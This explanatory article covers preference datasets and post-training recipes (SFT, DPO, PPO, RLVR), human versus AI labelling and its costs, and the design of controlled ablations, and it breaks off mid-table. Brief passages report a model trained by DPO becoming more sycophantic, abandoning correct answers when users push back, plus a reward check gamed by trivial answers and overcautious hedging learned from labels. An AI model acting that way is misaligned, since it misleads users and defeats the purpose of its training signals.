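# Choosing Preference Datasets and Training Recipes for Alignment by Systematic Ablation

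## What are preference data, training recipes and ablations?

A large language model is first trained to predict text. This stage, called pretraining, uses an enormous body of writing to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, often billions of them) so that it gives a high probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model holds a lot of knowledge, but it continues questions more readily than it answers them. Verma notes in *What Broke & Why* (2026) that a model asked for the capital of France may go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because quiz questions tend to come in lists.

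Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining, and it aims to make the model useful and well behaved. A recipe is the full set of choices in post-training: which data, which stages in which order, and which algorithms and settings. Most recipes rely on preference data, which are records of judgments that one response to a prompt is better than another. Developers can take these from many public datasets or make their own. They mostly make such choices by ablation, which means changing one part of the recipe, training again and comparing the two models. Most published comparisons involve open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, because the leading companies rarely publish their ablations.

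### One prompt through a recipe

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) trained a family of open models in three stages, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) kept the same three stages.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The developer supplies a prompt with a good answer, and training raises the probability of each token in that answer. Tülu 3 used about 939,000 prompts at this stage. The model learns to answer prompts in a particular format and tone, but it learns only by imitation, because an SFT example doesn't include a worse answer for comparison.

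Preference training supplies that. It needs two responses to the same prompt and a mark on the better one, and the record of all three is a preference pair:

| Part of the pair | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Explain in exactly two sentences why the sea is salty. |
| Chosen | Rain and rivers dissolve minerals from rock and carry them to the sea. The water leaves again by evaporation, but the salt stays behind. |
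| Rejected | The sea is salty because it contains salt. Many animals live in it, and it covers most of the planet. |

Both responses keep to two sentences, so the preference between them depends only on their judged quality. Training on the pair makes the first kind of answer more likely relative to the second.

The third stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes its own responses and a program checks each one. In the salty sea example, the program would count sentences and give a reward of 1 for two sentences and 0 for any other number. Ettinger and colleagues check mathematics against a reference answer and code against test cases. Their algorithm samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes those with rewards above the group's average more likely. They discard any group in which every response earns the same reward, because the model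 can't learn from it.

It is hard to raise a program's score with pleasing wording, but the program can still measure the wrong thing, as Verma warns. For example, the sentence counter would give full marks to "The sea is salty. That is why." This is one reason recipes keep a stage for judged quality. Ettinger and colleagues also include some judged quality in the last stage, where a second language model scores open-ended chat responses between 0 and 1 because no program can check them.

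The pattern is older than RLVR. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training recipe most later recipes adapt. OpenAI used SFT on about 13,000 prompts, then trained a reward model (a model that scores responses) on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, all made by people, and then used reinforcement learning against that reward model on 31,000 prompts.

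### Who marks the better response

People are now one of several sources of preference labels. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 preference datasets whose labels came from paid or volunteer annotators, votes on websites, and other language models.

The form of the question matters when humans annotate. Ouyang and colleagues showed a contractor between four and nine responses at once and asked for a ranking, which yields six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. Other interfaces ask for a comparison on a graded scale. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on post-training, describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on Claude that has no midpoint, so the annotator must lean one way. The public comparison site Chatbot Arena allowed ties. Almost everyone then reduces the answer to a chosen and a rejected response before training, so "slightly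 better" and "far better" end up as the same record.

Preference data can be built from website votes without annotators. A comment with many upvotes becomes the chosen response and a comment with few becomes the rejected one. However, a comment can get many upvotes because it is funny or was posted early, not only because it is correct.

An LLM judge is a language model that rates or compares responses in place of a person. It is much cheaper than an annotator, and the Tülu 3 pipeline shows how its ratings become pairs:

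1. For each prompt, Lambert and colleagues drew four models at random from a pool and collected a response from each.
2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness.
3. They averaged the four ratings of each response.
4. The response with the highest average became the chosen one, and they picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages.

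Suppose the average scores are 4.75, 4.5, 3.25 and 2. The first response is the chosen one. The rejected one is picked at random from the rest, so it could be nearly as good (4.5) or plainly bad (2), and the gap in quality varies from pair to pair.

Programs can also label pairs when part of the task is checkable. A correct solution to a maths problem is preferred to an incorrect one. For instructions, Lambert describes asking a model to describe the ocean in all lowercase, asking again without the lowercase condition, and preferring the response that obeys it. Code can confirm the label with very little compute.

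Preference pairs can even be labeled without a judge to compare the responses. For one of their preference datasets, Ettinger and colleagues took every chosen response from Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, and every rejected response from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about fifty times smaller. They assumed that the larger model usually writes the better answer. This approach, called delta learning, relies on the gap in quality between the two responses, so the chosen response need not be excellent.

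Preference data also differs in who wrote the responses. On-policy responses come from the model being trained (the "policy" in reinforcement learning), while off-policy responses come from other models or from people. The argument for on-policy data is that it corrects mistakes the model actually makes, whereas off-policy pairs may contrast two answers it would never have given. In practice, a pair can mix both kinds of response. The pairs that Lambert and colleagues count as on-policy have one response from their own SFT model and the other from a different model. Their starting mix had 19,444 of these pairs and 96,911 fully off-policy pairs.

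### From pairs to a trained model

Turning a pile of pairs into a training signal takes a model of how preferences arise. Almost all of this work uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, and suppose that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward. The probability that a judge prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$ is then

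$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores counts. Equal scores give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

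Nobody can observe the hidden scores, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs one number in place of text. Its training minimizes this loss:

$$L_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the parameters of the reward model, $r_\phi$ for the score it gives, $D$ for the preference dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over its pairs, and $\log$ for the natural logarithm. The loss is small when the reward model scores chosen responses well above rejected ones.

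The next step uses those scores to train the language model itself. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the reinforcement learning algorithm that InstructGPT used for this. The model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the parameters in limited steps to make high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_\pi,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\, r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \,\right]$$

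The symbol $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually the SFT model. $D_\pi$ is a set of prompts, which need no labels. The notation $y\sim\pi_\theta$ means the responses are fresh samples from the model in training, so PPO is on-policy throughout.

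The second term is the KL penalty. Its log-ratio, averaged over the model's own responses, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference and is zero when the two agree. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the model can drift towards strange text that the reward model overrates, since a reward model is only reliable on responses like those it learned from.

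All this takes a separate reward model and a great deal of text generation. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around both. Their starting point is that the objective above has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward. $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

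$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The trouble is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But the Bradley–Terry formula only uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the loss for DPO (direct preference optimization):

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(x,y_c) - \beta\, h_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

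where $h_\theta(x,y)$ is short for the log-ratio that already appeared in the KL penalty: the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ divided by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$.

The DPO loss has the same form as the reward model loss, but with $\beta$ times a log-ratio replacing each score, so the language model itself serves as the reward model.

For example, let $\beta$ be 0.1. Suppose that at some point in training the log-ratio of the chosen response is +2, which makes it about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model. The log-ratio of the rejected response is −1, which makes it about 0.37 times as likely. The margin inside $\sigma$ is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3. The implied probability that the chosen response wins is $\sigma(0.3)$, or 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574, about 0.554. Before the first step, both log-ratios were 0, so the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.693. Training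 has lowered the loss on this pair, but it is still well above 0.

If the log-ratios are instead −1 and −4, the margin is still 0.3 and the loss still 0.554, but both responses have become less likely than they were at the start. Lambert describes this as a subtle risk of DPO in *Lecture 6* of the same course. The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios, so the probability of the chosen response can fall as long as that of the rejected one falls faster.

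DPO is simpler to run than PPO and takes less compute, but only experiments can show which trains the better model. DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, so even responses the model wrote itself become less like what it would write now as training changes it. PPO uses the pairs only to train a reward model, which then scores new responses that the language model writes during training. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) scores the model's own responses with a ready-made reward model, and it uses only the prompts from HH-RLHF, a well-known dataset of human preferences, instead of its preference pairs.

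### What an ablation is

An ablation is an experiment that removes, adds or changes one component of a recipe, keeps the rest fixed and measures the difference. The comparison is controlled when the models trained with and without the change share the same starting model, other settings and tests.

For example, a developer might use DPO to train a model on a preference dataset of 20,000 chat pairs and 10,000 maths pairs, then test the result.

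| Run | Chat score | Maths score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: chat pairs and maths pairs | 50 | 40 |
| Remove the maths pairs | 51 | 33 |
| Add 10,000 safety pairs | 47 | 40 |
| Swap the LLM judge that labelled the chat pairs | 52 | 40 |

Removing a component tests whether the recipe still needs it. Here, removing the maths pairs lowers the maths score by 7 points, so the recipe seems to need them. Adding a component tests whether it improves the existing recipe, and here adding the safety pairs lowers the chat score by 3 points. Swapping one component for another of the same kind is the cleanest test of the three because the amount of data stays the same.

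Removing the maths pairs also shrank the dataset by a third, which might have caused the drop in the maths score. The developer can check with a fifth run that replaces the maths pairs with 10,000 extra chat pairs. If the maths score stays near 33, the drop came from losing the maths pairs, not from the smaller dataset.

Removing a source and adding it can also give different results. Suppose two maths sources teach much the same thing. Adding either one to the chat pairs raises the maths score from 33 to 40, but removing either one from a mix with both changes nothing. A developer who only ran removals could conclude that neither source matters and drop both.

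Real ablations look much like this, with more columns. When Ettinger and colleagues chose SFT data for a reasoning model, they started from a base of 100,000 examples and added up to 100,000 from one source at a time. Adding examples of precise instructions raised an instruction-following score from 35.7 to 70.4 but lowered a coding score from 35.4 to 25.0. Replacing the code data in the base with another code dataset lowered the average over all tests from 39.2 to 34.5. The replacement is the better-controlled result, because the additions could double the training set.

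Researchers can also ablate whole training recipes. Ivison and colleagues split preference training into four components (the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used during PPO) and varied them one at a time, always starting from the same 13-billion-parameter model. To compare DPO with PPO, they used the same preference pairs for both and cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs.

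### Why the choice of pairs is a question of alignment

This work matters for more than test scores, because a developer's intentions reach the model only through training. For any quality that no program can check, people define "better" through the preference pairs. A company may publish a document on how its model should behave, but Lambert points out that how such a document shapes the data, and how the data shapes behaviour, remains largely unaudited.

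Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on the preferences of about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The contractors followed instructions that the researchers wrote, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. The researchers suspected that they had caused this sort of hedging by telling the contractors to reward humility about what one knows.

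The labels can also teach a model behaviour that nobody specified. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model drops a correct answer when the user pushes back. The rate was about 12% for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model after SFT. They then trained that model with DPO on pairs of responses from the large and the small Qwen3 model. Hardly any of the pairs showed a user pushing back. With the large model's responses as the chosen ones, the rate rose to 35%. When they reversed the labels and kept every prompt and response the same, it fell to 0.6%. Presumably nobody would want the second model, which had learned to prefer the answers of a far weaker one, but this is a strong controlled comparison because only the labels differed.

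## Why is human preference data scarce, and when can AI judgments replace it?

Preference pairs originally came from human judgments, which are still the hardest kind to get. A developer usually has to hire a company that recruits and manages annotators, and the contract often forbids releasing the data. A language model can label the same pairs for about a hundredth of the price. In published tests on general chat and summaries, models trained on AI labels mostly do as well as those trained on ordinary human labels. Human labels still add value when annotators have guidance and tools to check what they read. There is little evidence on how well AI labels work for expert tasks.

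### How developers buy human judgments

Collecting preferences well is one of the least documented parts of post-training, and the fullest public account comes from a practitioner. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of a small contract, worth about $500,000, that delivers data in weekly batches over about six weeks.

A buyer first has to find a vendor, and newcomers may have to wait because vendors can organize only so many annotators at once and favour customers with large budgets or well-known names. Vendors often discount the first batches to win repeat business. Buyers must book annotators for mathematics and code weeks ahead, and they can't always delay the start because the vendor has already scheduled its workforce. Lambert also reports repeated cases of vendors delivering what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or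 financial action.

The two sides then agree on many pages of written instructions covering priorities and corner cases. These documents are normally private, but OpenAI published the instructions for InstructGPT in 2022. Lambert recovered a copy and put it back online after the original disappeared.

During the first weeks of delivery, the buyer calibrates the process by inspecting each batch, training on it and telling the vendor what to change. Buyers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

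This only works if the buyer's training code and tests are ready when the first batch arrives. Without them, a team can't tell the vendor what is going wrong, and it may spend the last weeks of the contract paying for comparisons between responses from a model it has little confidence in.

Developers prefer on-policy responses, which come from the model being trained, so human preference data becomes outdated as the model changes and a developer may need to buy it again. Lambert cites Llama 2, a 2023 model for which Meta collected preferences in 14 stages. He thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never reached a final model.

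### Why so few human judgments are public

The default terms of these contracts often prohibit the buyer from publishing the data. A company that sees the data as a competitive advantage also has little reason to negotiate for the right to publish it. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

Human labels are scarce in public preference data. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources whose licences allowed reuse. They put every pair with an original human label into a pool of fewer than a million, so people had labelled at most about one pair in forty.

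The main exception is NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 comparisons that anyone may use commercially, more than four times as many as the previous edition. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions worked on it. Scale AI managed the general, science and coding work, and a company called Translated managed the work in other languages. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the science questions and software engineering experience for the code.

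Three to five people judged each pair independently. They chose from six options, from "much better" to "slightly better" in each direction, or marked both responses as invalid, then explained their judgment in a sentence or two. They could search the web but could not use language models. Even at the minimum of three per pair, this required more than 120,000 judgments, not counting any the researchers discarded, and few academic groups could pay for that many.

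Some smaller releases come from people who use a service for their own purposes. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes 6,858 votes from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where users ask two anonymous models to build a website and vote for the one they prefer. The researchers removed ties and kept only votes from users who spent one to ten minutes with the websites. Researchers don't have to pay annotators for votes like these, but the users decide what to ask.

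Older human datasets are still available, but Wang and colleagues consider them poor by current standards. They point to HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, and to the volunteer project Open Assistant. Each had limited quality control or compared responses from weak models.

The next generation of public datasets mostly used AI labels. The best known, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's ratings of responses from many models. These labels can also come with restrictions, because OpenAI's terms of use may limit their commercial use.

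### What a judgment costs

In 2023, a human label comparing two summaries of a Reddit post cost about eleven times as much as an AI label, according to calculations in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024). (The abbreviations stand for reinforcement learning from AI feedback and from human feedback.) A person would read 304 words, at Google Cloud's rate of about 11 cents per 50 words. GPT-4 would read 830 tokens and write 61, and would do this twice because the study showed it each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position.

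AI labels have become much cheaper since then. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference at $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a preference from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) gives more exact figures. Its human price is based on the cost of an earlier dataset of about 39,000 samples and includes only the annotators' labour. Its AI price covers using one open model to write the conversations and another to label them.

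| Estimate | Human label | AI label | Human price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 prices | $0.67 | $0.06 | 11 |
| *Human or Synthetic?*, helpfulness | $1.30–$1.55 | $0.0102 | 127–152 |
| *Human or Synthetic?*, summaries | $1.30–$1.55 | $0.0194 | 67–80 |
| Lambert, 2026 | $1 to over $10 | under $0.01 | over 100 |

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of judging preference data with GPT-4o for the full Tülu 3 recipe at about $10,000. That covered 271,000 prompts, at about 3.7 cents each. GPT-4o rated four responses per prompt on four qualities, so each of the 16 ratings cost less than a quarter of a cent.

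At $1.30 to $1.55 per comparison, a single human judgment for each of those prompts would cost between $352,000 and $420,000. At $10, it would cost $2.7 million. The human budget would also buy less, because one comparison covers only two of the four responses. (Geng and colleagues later matched Tülu 3's scores with pairs that needed no judge at all.)

Human annotation costs much more when the task needs expertise. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compared two ways of assessing professional work, the data company Snorkel AI typically paid the annotators it recruited $100 to $150 an hour, depending on seniority and practice area. Lawyers from several firms also took part pro bono.

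Long responses cost more to annotate. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), annotators are told to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair of research reports, and at least three people judge every pair. At $100 to $150 an hour, wages for three annotators would come to between $50 and about $113 per pair. A $500,000 contract would then buy about 4,400 to 10,000 pairs, even with no vendor markup.

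### What happens when a model replaces the annotators

Lee and colleagues ran the best-known direct test. They took existing datasets of human preferences for summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless replies, and had PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, label the same pairs again. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a copy of the smallest PaLM 2 model by reinforcement learning. Human evaluators compared the trained models' outputs without knowing which model had produced which.

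Both methods produced longer answers, which may have swayed the evaluators, so the researchers also estimated the results for answers of equal length.

| Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | 73% | 71% |
| The same, at equal length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the SFT model's | 64% | 63% |
| The same, at equal length | 61% | 61% |
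| Replies rated harmless | 76% | 88% |
| The same, at equal length | 78% | 91% |

The differences on the first two tasks were not statistically significant. When evaluators compared the two trained models directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. For harmless replies, AI labels did clearly better. For summaries, combining AI and human labels worked no better than using human labels alone.

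Reward models trained on human labels agreed with human judgments held out from training more often than those trained on AI labels did, by 79.3% to 74.2% for summaries and 76.0% to 67.8% for helpful replies. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because the held-out judgments came from the same pool of annotators as the human training labels. The lower accuracy of the reward models trained on AI labels didn't lead to a worse language model in either case.

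Smaller labellers agreed with people less often. On summaries, PaLM 2 Large matched the human choice 78.0% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the next size down and 62.7% for the smallest. Yet a model trained on the smallest labeller's judgments still beat the SFT model 68% of the time.

Lee and colleagues compare the 78% with the 73% to 77% rate at which the original human annotators agreed with one another. This comparison favors the AI labels because, for summaries, they measured AI agreement only on pairs where the annotator had expressed a strong preference, and such pairs are presumably easier.

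The human labels in the comparison were also a modest baseline. Those for helpful and harmless replies came from HH-RLHF, which Wang and colleagues later described as low in quality. The experiment is good evidence that a 2023 language model could replace ordinary paid annotators on short, general tasks, but careful specialists might have been harder to match.

The choice of AI judge seems to matter little among strong models. Tülu 3 gave five judges the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and responses, trained a model on each judge's preferences with DPO, and averaged the results over 12 tests. The table also shows two of those tests separately, one for following precise instructions and one for open-ended chat.

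| Judge | Average | Precise instructions | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 60.4 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 59.9 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 60.1 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 58.2 | 18.6 |

The best and worst averages are 0.7 points apart. When the team repeated the SFT stage five times for its 8-billion-parameter model with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training), the averages varied by 0.3 points, so the order of the top few judges could easily be luck. The team picked GPT-4o because it was convenient, fast and cheaper per request. A developer worried about a provider's terms could use Llama 3.1 405B, whose parameters are public, and lose almost nothing on these tests.

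This comparison included no human judge, so it can't reveal biases that the five AI judges share. If all five overrate confident or lengthy answers, the five models trained on their judgments would all learn to give such answers, and their scores would still be similar.

### What people add when they have help

Liu and colleagues ran the most informative test of human labels by varying how the annotators worked. They started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of reward model tests, had people check additional preference pairs under three conditions, and trained a new reward model on each resulting set of pairs.

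| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidance for judging it | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a protocol for using them | 74.2 | +3.2 |

In the second condition, each pair came with notes written by language models. The notes described the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good response should offer, and how to choose between the two responses. The third condition added a strict protocol. Annotators had to check facts with a search engine, and for code they used a language model to run the program and verify the result. They could consult leading models but could not let them make the decision.

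The same people worked under all three conditions, with a different set of pairs for each but a similar mix of tasks. Before the experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each set and found that the scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided human labels is within that range and may not be real, while the 3.2-point gain is far outside it.

In a related ablation, Liu and colleagues tested AI labels on their own by having a group of language models vote on which pairs to keep. The average score rose by only 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points from human checking in the same experiment. AI labels improved by 0.9 points when the models could first see similar pairs that people had already checked.

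The two experiments tested different things, which may explain why these results look like the opposite of what Lee and colleagues found. Lee and colleagues replaced ordinary human labels and measured the trained language model. Liu and colleagues tried to improve an already good reward model and measured only that reward model. Unaided people also helped little in their experiment. The improvement came from checking, and most of the checking tools were AI systems. Their ablation also covered only the first of eight rounds of labelling, because repeating the whole process would have taken too long.

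Liu and colleagues used people sparingly in their full pipeline. Each of the eight rounds went as follows:

1. They trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labelled.
2. They tested it on pairs that people had checked, to find where it went wrong.
3. For each of those pairs, they looked up similar pairs in the unchecked pool, and took more of them where the reward model had done badly.
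4. Language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-checked examples in front of them.

In the third step, the number of similar pairs the pipeline fetches depends on $p$, the probability that the reward model gives to the response people preferred. If $p$ is 0.5 or lower, the reward model has made a mistake and the pipeline fetches eight pairs. If $p$ is higher, it fetches $8(1-p)$ pairs, rounded up, so it fetches fewer when the reward model is more confident. For example, it fetches four pairs when $p = 0.6$ and one when $p = 0.9$.

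Human labels in this design are mostly used to find errors and guide the AI judges. In a separate analysis, the combined method reached 93% agreement with human judgments on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones. Human labels alone reached 81% and 76%, and AI labels alone reached 75% and 63%.

Other methods, including one from the Allen Institute for AI, send difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model. Lambert reports that this kind of split works best on broader sets of tests that include some reasoning.

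### Why leading companies still pay for people

The companies with the best models keep buying human labels, although academic results suggest that most developers can do without them. Lambert writes that these companies treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, despite having the strongest language models available for the job.

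Companies' hiring of human annotators is weaker evidence than an experiment. They also hire people to write prompts and set very hard tasks, so the hiring doesn't show that they value preference labels in particular. Nobody outside these companies knows how they balance human and AI preferences in their latest models. They may have run the right ablation and found that human labels work better, or they may be buying human labels out of habit.

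Human labels may be worth more than the academic tests suggest. One plausible reason is Lambert's rule of thumb that human preferences have high noise (mistakes that vary from label to label) and low bias (mistakes that always point the same way), while AI preferences have low noise and high bias.

Collecting several labels for each comparison can cancel random errors. Suppose each annotator picks the better response 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority of three annotators is then right about 84% of the time, and the majority of five about 90%. But if an AI judge always favours the longer response, asking it five times doesn't help when the shorter one is better, and a model trained on its labels learns to write longer responses.

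Lee and colleagues tried something like this by having their AI labeller write 16 separate explanations for each pair of summaries and averaging the verdicts. Agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, with the largest fall when the explanations varied most. This may be because the added randomness made the explanations worse.

The rule is only rough, because people share biases too. Lambert lists a weakness for flattery, long answers and responses that begin well. Adding more annotators won't cancel these. AI judges have a more specific problem, self-preference. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to resemble it. Preference pairs may therefore be skewed when the same model writes some of the responses and judges them all.

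Lambert recommends that a team starting out use AI feedback first, and expects larger operations to add human data eventually. This order makes sense because AI labels are cheap enough that a team can regenerate them all if it finds a flaw, while relabeling with people would mean another contract.

Companies also buy human judgments to test finished models. Lambert reports that Arena reached about $100 million in annualized revenue in 2026, within about eight months of launching a paid service in which users compare models for companies.

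### What the tests leave out

The evidence for replacing human labels with AI judgments is weakest for expert work. Lee and colleagues, whose results favour AI labels, still argue that trained human experts should be the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law. Wang and colleagues knew of no evidence on how well a language model can act as a specialist annotator. Expert labels are also the most expensive human labels, so a good substitute would save the most money there.

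All the AI labellers in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and Liu and colleagues could not afford to use the strongest reasoning models of the time for large-scale labelling. Current models are much more capable, so the gain of 0.1 points from AI labels alone probably understates what a developer could get today. Finding out by how much would require repeating the experiment.

Better judges won't settle what to do when people disagree. Disagreement is removed from most datasets before training. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments of each pair of responses, and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3.

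Suppose five annotators give −2, −2, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first response. The three closest judgments are 1, 2 and 2, and their average rounds to 2, so the final label favours the second response. The label doesn't record that two of the five annotators preferred the first. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset's high agreement score (0.89, where 1 is perfect) is partly due to this filtering.

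Such filtering makes sense if the two dissenters were careless, but it removes a real preference if they valued different things in an answer than the others did. One of the field's open questions, according to Lambert, is whether disagreement is noise or signal.

The protocol that worked best for Liu and colleagues has a similar drawback. It tells annotators which qualities to look for in each pair, which makes their labels more consistent, but the researchers warn that it may miss the preferences of minorities. Language models wrote the first version of that guidance, so even the human labels partly reflect AI judgments about what makes a good answer. About a quarter of the pairs in their collection had medium or high controversy, and the guidance matters most for these.

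The choice of vendor can also affect labels. In HelpSteer3, annotators at Scale AI often judged one response clearly better, while those at Translated tended to rate the two responses about equal. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgments, although the prompts for Translated may also have been easier. A buyer with labels from only one vendor could not detect this difference.

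A developer who uses an AI judge still has to consider whose preferences count. The judge's preferences come from its own post-training, which another company designed, using annotators and instructions that the developer usually can't see. Lee and colleagues warn that the model being trained can absorb and amplify the judge's biases.

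## How is a fair comparison of datasets or recipes designed?

To compare two preference datasets fairly, a developer trains the same starting model on the same number of examples from each, tunes the training settings separately for each dataset, and repeats the runs with new seeds. The developer compares the resulting models on the same tests, then checks the choice on other tests that played no part in it. Published comparisons rarely include all of these steps, because every extra run takes computing time. Some shortcuts do little harm, but others, such as using one learning rate for every dataset, can reverse the result.

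### What has to stay the same

Using the same starting model matters most, because the model often affects scores more than the data does. Lambert and colleagues trained several base models on the same Tülu 3 SFT data. On competition maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5 and Qwen 2.5 7B, a slightly smaller model, scored 49.4. If one group tests dataset A on Llama and another tests dataset B on Qwen, a reader can learn almost nothing about the data by comparing the two scores.

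Smaller details can also affect scores, such as the chat template, which is the fixed text that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. On an early version of the Tülu 3 data, average scores ranged from 51.6 to 53.0 across five templates. This 1.4-point spread is as large as many reported differences between datasets.

The same team noticed that its SFT models did worse than models trained with other software, and traced most of the gap to how the code averaged the loss. Suppose one response has 10 tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 1. If the software processes them together and averages over all the tokens, the loss is (20 + 90)/100 = 1.1, and the long response counts nine times as much as the short one. If it processes them separately to save memory and then averages the two averages, the loss is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, and both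 responses count equally. So two runs with identical data and settings can train differently just because one machine had more memory. The team switched to summing the losses, which gives every token the same weight.

The cleanest data comparisons keep the prompts and responses the same and change only the labels. Geng and colleagues did this to test their rule of always preferring the larger model's response. They trained one model on labels from this rule and another on labels from GPT-4o. The two sets of labels agreed on 80.5% of pairs, and the trained models did about equally well on everything except AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended chat. A result from one starting model may not hold for another, so it is useful to test a second. Geng and colleagues also tried their recipe on Olmo 2 7B, where it beat the original preference data by 0.2 points on average.

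When the prompts differ, a developer should count prompts as well as pairs. Lambert and colleagues expanded one dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by recombining responses to the same prompts, and the average score barely changed. Two datasets with the same number of pairs can therefore differ greatly in how much useful data they contain.

The wording of a test prompt can change which model scores higher. The Tülu 3 team tried two prompts on one set of maths problems. With solved examples in the prompt, an earlier Tülu model scored 21.7 and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 21.2. With plain instructions to reason before answering, they scored 13.6 and 54.7. A developer should settle such details before comparing datasets and keep them the same for every model.

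### Which combinations to train

The final Tülu 3 preference mixes drew on eight sources. Each source can be in or out, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations. Training the 8-billion-parameter model with DPO took 10 hours on eight H100s (NVIDIA chips for AI training), or 80 GPU-hours. At that rate, the main designs would cost:

| Design | Runs | GPU-hours |
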